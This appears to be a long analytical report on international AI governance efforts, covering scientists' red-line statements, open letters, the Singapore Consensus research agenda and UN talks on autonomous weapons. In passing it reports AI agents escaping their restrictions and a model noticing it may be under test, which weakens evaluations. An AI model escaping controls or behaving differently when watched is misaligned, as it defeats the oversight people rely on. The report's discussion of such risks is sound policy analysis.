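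In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries met as individuals in Pugwash, a village in Canada. Scientists have held Pugwash conferences ever since. The conferences and one of their founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

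Historians generally say Pugwash laid the groundwork for treaties but did not cause them. At a 1964 meeting in India, two American participants argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Most of their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences, and the scientists' conversations were one of several reasons Soviet thinking had changed.

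An earlier effort had limited success. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was willing to accept a few, but the governments could not agree on inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground testing to continue.

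The dialogues resemble Pugwash most in who attends. Several Chinese participants have influence with their government, such as Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. But AI agreements are much harder to verify than nuclear test bans, because seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, while a company can train or copy a model with little outward sign. The Venice signatories recognised this and asked for research into auditing software and chips.

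Nuclear weapons and AI differ in two other ways that matter as much. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could agree to limit them, but private companies build most advanced AI, so governments would first have to control those companies. The argument over missile defence took eight years to reach a treaty, whereas the UN panel's estimate of the pace of AI already looks too slow after five months.

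### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 a much larger group took up the idea of red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on them internationally, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people eventually signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, as did Yao, Xue Lan and both future co-chairs of the UN panel.

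The organisers got this breadth partly by not specifying the red lines. They gave examples, from autonomous weapons to AI that poses as human, but endorsed none and left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The earlier Beijing statement, which had 24 signatories, was more precise. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the organisers suggested that states draft red lines, scientists publish standards for verifying them, and international forums endorse the result by the end of 2026, with a binding treaty to follow later.

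The organisers also overstated what states had already committed to. They listed a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states", although UNESCO's recommendation is not binding. The other precedent they cited was an understanding between the United States and China to keep nuclear decisions under human control, which covers only one use of AI.

With less than a month left, governments are not close to meeting the deadline. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada issued with other governments on 9 November, opens by supporting AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", an aim no government would object to. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) still treated global guardrails as something to be secured. It suggested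 that Britain use its G20 presidency to pursue them, and said Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

### The letters after the summer's incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face led people in the AI industry to ask for outside rules. *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outran human oversight. According to Fortune, they reason that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so a neutral party has to check that everyone is slowing down.

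In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. About 400 scientists from 34 countries replied in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary promises were not enough. Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they proposed an international body to write standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that it would eventually make public. They also proposed that developers at first keep such models cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight.

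The proposals are narrower and more practical than the Beijing red lines. An inspector can more easily check whether a company has disconnected a test system from the internet than judge whether a model seeks power. David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of the drafters, told BetaKit in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters had consulted both AI and security specialists. Hinton and Bengio were among nearly 70 Canadians who signed.

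Governments' responses have been mixed. Days before the letter, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover an experiment inside an American laboratory. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would oversee testing and release and collect incident reports. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

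### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. He may be right about the cause, but the letter's proposals would still make sense, because other industries use standards and incident registers against engineering failures. His argument is a stronger objection to the IDAIS statements, whose signatories ask governments to adopt sweeping controls because catastrophe is possible.

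Critics can also say that the organisers pick the participants. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend, and six people signed all four of the first statements, which suggests a settled group. The statements therefore cannot show what most AI researchers in China or elsewhere believe, but they do show that well-informed people from China and the West can agree on concrete wording. That is evidence against the view that cooperation between the two sides is impossible.

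The most damaging criticism of the statements is that nobody enforces them. The Beijing signatories did not run countries, and only the few who headed companies controlled AI models. American and Chinese diplomats spent the summer of 2026 recruiting governments to rival projects. The signatories' best answer is that ready-made proposals are useful after an accident. In October 2023, when hardly anyone was interested, they asked governments to track AI incidents. Three years later, 400 scientists and the head of OpenAI were also asking for incident reporting, although the break-ins probably persuaded them more than the old statements did.

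### The four tests

The Beijing statement is only partly specific. Laboratories can test for self-copying and cyberattack skills, but the words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave the other red lines open to interpretation. The London signatories' one-year forecast about cyberattacks was more specific.

The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research endorsed registration and burden-of-proof requirements that would apply to their own companies, which is more than most members of official panels have done. But they signed the statement as individuals, and their companies did not have to change anything.

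The Beijing red lines statement passes the test of acceptance by rivals in the same limited way as the UN panel's report, since leading scientists from China and the West accepted the same wording but their governments did not. It fails the test of traceable change because the strongest candidate for such a change, Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, has other plausible origins. Because the statement passes only two tests, it falls short of a substantive agreement.

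The 2025 call had far more famous signatories but does worse, passing only the test of bringing Chinese and Western names together. It set a deadline but no specific red line, required nothing of its signatories, and has not produced the agreement it asked for. The October letter is more specific than either, but it is less than two months old, and no government has yet set up the body it proposes.

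## Agreeing on research instead of rules: the Singapore Consensus

The scientists in the private dialogues asked for binding limits on AI, which governments have not agreed to. In 2025 and 2026, Singapore brought together researchers from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, many of them employees of competing companies, for the easier task of agreeing on what research would make AI safer. They published their agenda as the Singapore Consensus, which leaves aside what governments should do.

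### Why a small country asked about research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical work on making AI more trustworthy and excludes research on policy. The organisers relied on the fact that an American and a Chinese engineer can both want a better test for dangerous abilities without agreeing on who should run it or what should happen to a model that fails.

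Singapore was a plausible host because it talks to both the United States and China about AI. Its digital minister said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that the country had worked with the United States to align their approaches to governing AI, and had discussed AI safety with China in an official dialogue the year before. The timing also helped. The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, when some 8,500 people had come to Singapore for a machine-learning conference, so many of the researchers were probably already there.

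Better AI tests would also help Singapore itself, whichever power led the field. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the minister said Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete by being a place where people could trust the technology. She also worried about depending on foreign systems that a small country cannot fully inspect.

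### Who took part and what their names mean

Eight scientists prepared a draft before the 2025 meeting. They included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and three founders of the private dialogues: Bengio, Russell and Zhang. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and on research agendas from Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. They sent it to everyone attending, then revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments.

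The 2026 meeting ran from 17 to 19 May, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a web page by IMDA, the Singaporean regulator that organised the meeting. Participants came from 13 countries, two more than the year before. The drafting procedure was much the same, but the steering committee grew from eight people to 14. The new members included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI.

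The biggest change was that Chinese companies joined. In 2025 the contributors from China came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI. In 2026 employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei took part alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry were also represented. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from the US federal government.

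Being listed as a contributor to the Singapore Consensus is a weaker endorsement than signing a statement, as participants in the private dialogues do. The contributors all took part in a personal capacity, and the document is described as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus", so someone who objected to a passage could still be on the list. The contributors agreed that these subjects matter, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that not all of them agree on how to rank the research goals.

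### The research agenda

The 2025 agenda has three parts: assessing the risks of an AI system, building it to be trustworthy, and keeping control of it once people are using it.

One of the Singapore Consensus's priorities in risk assessment is a way for outsiders to test a company's model when neither side trusts the other. Ideally, the testers would have no direct access to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer would not know which tests they ran. This would protect the company's trade secrets and prevent it from preparing the model for the tests. The Singapore Consensus describes such arrangements as feasible. The remaining problems are building efficient infrastructure and deciding how much access each kind of test requires.

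The part on building trustworthy systems covers work from specifying what a system should do to checking that it does it. One priority is to choose training data more carefully. The 2026 writers cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training a model. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove safeguards that developers add at the end. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities they can limit in this way, or how to filter enormous datasets in many languages.

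The Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to monitor AI systems after deployment and to intervene when they behave unexpectedly. It also calls for research on how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. A warning was added in 2026 that developers could use such methods to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor, so some safety work may not make anyone safer.

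### What changed between the editions

By 2026 misuse and accidents had become more common, and the experts concluded that prevention was not enough. They added a fourth part to the agenda on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which covers measures such as repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
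|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society | A short passage under control | A separate fourth part |
| Open-weight models | Part of the discussion of tampering | A separate section, including tests of what a model can do after deliberate retraining |
| AI agents | Spread across several sections | Sections of their own and a companion report |
| Developers' own use of AI to build and check AI | No separate topic | A priority, because outsiders know little about it |
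| Sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users | Brief mentions | Priorities with their own lists of research |
| Science of measurement | A separate section | Part of the section on testing |
| Editing a trained model to correct specific faults | A separate section | No section |
| Shutdown and override | Separate topics under control | Mainly in the companion report on agents |

The Singapore Consensus also gave more weight to tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. It cites Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI systems. Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often mentioned that it might be in a test, which made the results unreliable as evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

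Some of the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* is already out of date. It repeats the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. It came out in July, after OpenAI's agents had begun to escape their restrictions, but does not discuss the incident.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also moved closer to policy. It still calls itself "not a policy document", but it adds a guide for policymakers that sorts the research into seven subjects, from cyberattacks to child safety. It asks governments to make developers more transparent, and it argues that describing AI as a race between global powers serves no country's people. Its contributors included employees of companies from both sides of the supposed race.

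### What rivals would share, and what they would keep

The Consensus rests on the idea that some safety work is useful to everyone and can be shared without giving up much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. The Consensus calls the equivalent topics in AI "areas of mutual interest", drawing partly on a study of where geopolitical rivals could cooperate.

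Data filters are the clearest example of work that competing companies can share. No developer benefits from images of child abuse or instructions for biological weapons in its training data, so a company loses no advantage by sharing a filter that removes them. The Singapore Consensus also lists thresholds for unacceptable risk, reports of serious incidents, and common standards for identifying AI agents online as areas of shared interest.

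Other work is harder to share. Tegmark and colleagues wrote that a company or country might want to warn others that a new model could help criminals, but might be more reluctant to share methods for drawing out dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss. Testers need these methods to learn the worst a model can do, but criminals could use them to draw out the same abilities. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition describes better tests of dangerous abilities as a shared interest and omits this caveat. The edition does exclude "sensitive intellectual property" from the areas of expected cooperation.

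The Singapore Consensus may be too optimistic about hardware. Both editions propose research on chips that can confirm what computation they are running. The 2026 edition calls this an area of mutual interest because countries could check that others were keeping an agreement without seeing their secrets. But each country would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip the company sold there, including tracking and remote shutdown. Chinese scientists can support research on monitoring chips even if there is no prospect of Beijing accepting them.

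### What followed

Singapore's stated purpose was to speed up investment in safety research, so funding is the most relevant evidence of success. At the 2026 meeting, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She did not name the donors or the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the money was new or would have gone to the same laboratories anyway.

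Joint testing is also hard to credit to the Consensus. National AI safety institutes, including Singapore's, ran their first joint test in November 2024, five months before the first meeting. China does not belong to their network, but *Strengthening global AI Safety* records that Chinese specialists took part in a regional exercise that Singapore organised to find flaws in how advanced models handle Asian languages and values. That exercise also came before the Consensus. Singapore has continued such exercises, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* shows.

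Singapore has taken up some of the agenda at home and in standards bodies. According to Teo, in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, it is launching a scheme to accredit independent AI testers and working with two international standards organisations on a standard method for testing generative AI. Both efforts fit the Consensus's call for better outside testing, but Singapore had already started a pilot programme to match companies with testers before the scientists first met.

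The most concrete joint product is the companion report on AI agents. It contains ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The report compares American, Chinese, European and Singaporean guidance on each principle and describes what developers do in practice, so a company could use it to see how competitors handle a problem. However, it mostly collects existing practices. It is hard to find clear examples of new experiments or shared benchmarks that rival laboratories created because of the Consensus.

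#### From research back to rules

Singapore's ministers have since begun to address questions that the scientists avoided. In September 2026 a minister of state, Tan Kiat How, said that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on testing and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Three days later, CNA reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (*Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

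At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Shared incident reporting had been in the Consensus since 2025, so the scientists may have helped to prepare the proposal. But by October the break-in at Hugging Face had led Bengio, hundreds of other scientists and OpenAI's chief executive to ask for much the same thing.

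### A list without a budget

The list of priorities does not commit anyone to fund them. Neither edition sets a spending target, whereas the first statement from the private dialogues asked for a third of research budgets. A company whose employee contributed in Singapore could then cut its safety team without contradicting anything in the text.

The scientists also had an interest in the list, since they or their colleagues may receive the research funding. Bengio and Tegmark helped plan the meetings, and both editions include Bengio's proposal to use AI systems that do not act on their own as a check on AI agents, as well as research by Tegmark's group at MIT on supervising more capable systems. Funders should not treat the agenda as disinterested advice, though these proposals may well deserve support and a committee without specialists would have produced a worse agenda. Independent assessments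 are scarce, and the officials who praised the Consensus in *Strengthening global AI Safety* work for the regulator that organised it.

The 2026 writers themselves raise a more fundamental problem, that a shortage of research may not be the main obstacle to safety. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but that market incentives had not been enough to make them do so. On sexual deepfakes, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main need is for companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

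Research is still needed where nobody knows what a good rule would require. A regulator cannot usefully demand a reliable test for deception if every available test fails once a model recognises that it is being tested. The case for the Consensus is therefore strongest for testing and open-weight models, where existing methods are inadequate, and weakest for harms that companies already know how to reduce.

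### The four tests

The Singapore Consensus is specific enough for a funder to tell whether a project on filtering training data belongs to its agenda. But it includes no rankings, funding amounts or deadlines, so nobody could say whether the world was following it.

The Singapore Consensus did not require AI developers to give anything up. The 2026 finding that companies could have prevented many incidents is awkward for developers, and their employees helped produce the text. But those employees did not sign it, spoke only for themselves and made no commitments.

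The Singapore Consensus's best result is that rivals accepted it. It had contributors from more competing American and Chinese companies than any other text discussed so far. But their agreement was easier to get because it did not require any of them to give anything up.

The Singapore Consensus fails the test of traceable change for now, though the offers of funding could alter that if the donors publish what they funded. Its total of one and a half passes is the same as that of the WHO's guidance on health. Its wording is often precise, but it obliges nobody to act, so as a commitment it is close to rhetorical.

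## Military AI: government experts, commissions and unofficial talks

The researchers in Singapore agreed more easily because they left rules to governments. Since 2013 governments have discussed rules for one military use of AI, weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The states best able to build these weapons have been among the least willing to accept limits on them.

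Governments have kept military AI out of most other bodies. The UN Scientific Panel may not examine it, and the EU's AI Act does not cover it. Armies want to protect their secrets, and international humanitarian law already governs how they fight. It requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. The debate is therefore mostly about whether this law is enough when a machine picks the target. State delegates hold this debate in Geneva with advice from independent commissions, and American and Chinese specialists also meet unofficially.

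### The Geneva group and its 11 principles

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works for the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members follow instructions from their governments, and any party can block a text.

Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. Delegates have argued for years about how to define autonomous weapons, because a broad definition would cover equipment like the Harpy that armies already own, and a very narrow one might cover nothing that anyone has built.

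In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, these affirmed that the law of armed conflict continues to apply to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions about using them. Others asked states to check whether new weapons are legal, to guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and to avoid describing machines as if they were human. None of the 11 prohibited a weapon, so a state developing autonomous weapons could accept them all and continue.

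Two years later many countries wanted a ban. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, reports that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block the ban.

### Three years on a draft

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could read this as preparation for one, and opponents as preparation for a list of good practices. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the parties that the group had met formally for 30 days over the next three years, besides many informal meetings, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He revised a running draft, the "rolling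 text", as delegations commented.

The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far the delegates had got. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and of any whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. Much of this restates existing law, which already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. The measures for human control add more. States should limit the types of target a weapon can attack on its own, and where, for how long and how many times it can attack. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during an operation, and should be able to switch it off in time.

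Support for turning the draft into law was growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 such states. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of the states entitled to decide.

But the December draft opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Diplomats often use this rule because it lets them offer compromises without committing themselves early. It also lets a state reopen any paragraph on the last day, when the others have most to lose if the talks collapse.

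The United States and Russia used that opportunity in the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. Their diplomats heavily revised the text during the last 15 hours, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). Xinhua's summary, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), adds that this happened in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no civil-society observers in the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

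The table compares the December draft with the final report, as Human Rights Watch and EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describe it.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No mention |
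| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No mention of design or development |
| Predictability and reliability | No mention | No mention, after delegates had added and then deleted both |
| Parts of a weapon system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |

The deletion of design and development may matter most in practice, because although commanders can set limits on an attack, engineers decide much earlier how a system recognises a target and whether anyone can predict its behaviour. The negotiators also dropped a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets before a strike. Tan notes that a 2023 US Defense Department directive contains provisions similar to the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September. American delegates may have been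 avoiding an international commitment to rules that their own department was about to drop.

#### A broader definition, perhaps by accident

The change to the definition may have widened it. Under the earlier wording, a component belonged to a weapon system only if it was functionally integrated with the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system. Under the new wording, a sensor in a large network might count merely because it could help find a target. States might then have to review its legality as if it were a weapon.

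The chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided words that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. The disagreement illustrates how delegations can agree on the wording of a consensus text while putting off the dispute over its meaning.

The delegates had also argued over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The December draft would have covered a lethal system even when a particular use only caused injury or damaged equipment. The definition adopted in September refers to attacks that result in "loss of life", which makes it easier for a state to argue that a system designed to destroy radars falls outside it.

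#### What the adopted text still contains

The final report still defines the weapons, affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with it. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute, but he considered it a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

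Russia also welcomed the report, but interpreted it differently. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions and said that each state should choose its own methods of control. Türkiye went further, stating its understanding that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards. Because states can adopt the same text and interpret it in opposite ways, their consensus is weak evidence of how they will behave.

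### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties then met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. The week began with a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed on Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules, and most states supported adding a binding protocol to the convention by 2028.

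In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the last two days. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the outcome matches the Associated Press's.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
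| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the full title of the treaty under which the delegates were meeting refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on the use of certain weapons. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

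The loss of the word "protocol" probably matters more than the change of verb, which attracted most of the attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty in 2024. A mandate to "elaborate" a text can therefore mean writing a treaty, if it names a treaty as the goal. The Geneva mandate names only an instrument, and the parties will decide its legal status later, again by consensus.

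The consensus rule affects the wording because states that support a treaty have more reason to compromise than states that oppose one. If there is no decision, opponents remain free to build the weapons, as they want, while supporters get nothing. Supporters therefore concede wording bit by bit to keep the talks going. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) calls this "the minority rule".

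The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would be more pessimistic, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She argues that all the military powers are still taking part, with a text to work on and a date. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to write one elsewhere. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

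The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block its resolutions, but these are not binding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a 2025 resolution authorised a three-day meeting on military AI in 2026. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States warned that the resolution could lead to global governance of military AI.

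### Two independent commissions

Independent experts can publish conclusions that states would block in a consensus negotiation, but they then have to persuade those same states. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons began work in 2017 to advise the Geneva group. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin ran it with money from Germany's foreign ministry, and its members came from robotics, law, ethics and military studies.

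The panel's most useful idea was to stop looking for a technical boundary between autonomous and ordinary weapons, since almost any weapon can have some automatic functions. It recommended that states instead make human control the central requirement, in both design and use. Engineers have to design a weapon so that people can understand and intervene in what it does, and commanders have to use it in circumstances where people can actually do so. An off switch does not give an operator control of a drone if the operator has lost radio contact or is watching fifty other drones.

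The December 2025 draft reflects both halves of this idea, with measures for design and limits on use. The panel's influence is hard to establish because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the law of armed conflict, recommended limits on targets, duration and area in 2021, and its delegates were present in Geneva throughout. In August 2026, ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the definition or reduce its scope. If the panel did help to get design measures into the draft, the September deletions undid part of its work.

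The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain covered intelligence, logistics and advice to commanders as well as weapons. The Dutch government launched it at an international summit in The Hague in 2023, and Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, calls on armed forces to build legal and ethical requirements into AI systems from the start and apply them until each system goes out of service. It also calls for people to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

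The obvious place for governments to take up the commission's advice was the next summit in the series, which Spain hosted in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, according to the trade publication Capacity. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Both had been among the about 60 countries that endorsed the call to action in The Hague three years earlier.

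The decline extended beyond the commission. According to the legal forum Just Security, the United States has also suspended work on its own Political Declaration on responsible military AI, which had considerable support from like-minded states. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the summits can still help smaller countries write rules and train officials, whether or not the great powers attend. If so, the commission's report may be read in defence ministries that buy AI systems rather than in those that lead their development.

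### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. It is a Track 2 dialogue, like the scientists' meetings on extreme risks, but its participants are mostly specialists in defence and foreign policy. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who also attends the scientists' meetings, led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side.

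Much of the early work was on terminology. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, so an American proposing talks on AI safety may mean accidents while a Chinese listener thinks of national defence. In 2024 the participants published a joint glossary of AI terms. The glossary does not limit any weapon, but officials who negotiate on AI need shared definitions, and neither government had to take the political risk of proposing it.

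Participants also discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how to keep AI from taking over decisions in nuclear command, the people and equipment through which a leader orders a launch. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch, which creates pressure to automate, and a false alarm could start a war that neither country wants.

#### The statement by Biden and Xi

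On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the two leaders had publicly agreed on a limit to the military use of AI.

The dialogue may deserve credit because its participants had discussed the subject for years and some had close links with officials. Colin Kahl, an American participant, had been the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023. Chinese leaders rarely adopt foreign proposals on nuclear matters, so hearing the idea from their own experts first may have made it easier to accept.

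Official diplomacy offers another explanation for the agreement. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. That same month, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the three countries' promise. The US government therefore had its own reasons to ask for the sentence and its own channel for doing so. It is hard to find an official on either side who credits the unofficial talks. They probably helped make the idea familiar in Beijing, but the agreement might well have happened without them.

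The sentence was also narrower than the earlier promise by the Americans, British and French, which covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system had falsely detected incoming missiles would not breach the Lima statement.

#### Whether it still stands

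Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. In December 2024 Congress also wrote into American law a related principle that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That law does not depend on who is president or on relations with China.

However, the two governments have not agreed on what the statement covers or how either could check the other's compliance. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a draft General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The Canadian research centre CIGI, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes both the United States and China as abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI in war.

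Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their nuclear forces. Unofficial talks continue, and in July 2026 specialists from the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI and elsewhere met publicly to discuss AI in nuclear weapon systems. The Lima sentence remains a political commitment, but it depends on two governments that say little about it.

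### The four tests

The Geneva group's September report passes one test fully and another in part. It is partly specific. A military lawyer could apply its definition to many real weapons, but states disagree about what its words on human control require. It fails the test of burden, because the states with the most advanced weapons removed the provisions that would have burdened them most, and others recorded that the rest added nothing to existing law. Its great strength is that rivals accepted it. Russia and Ukraine, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan are all parties to the convention, and their governments, not just their scientists, had to let the text through. No army is known to have changed a weapon or a procedure because of the report.

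The November mandate does no better. It sets a specific date, 2028, but its subject is vague, and so far it has led only to another two years of meetings. The 2019 principles pass only the test of acceptance by rivals. They are rhetorical because a state could follow all of them without changing anything.

The two commissions gave more precise advice than the delegates could adopt, so they meet the test of specificity. Their members took on no obligations on behalf of any army, and there is no clear case of a state changing its policy because of either commission.

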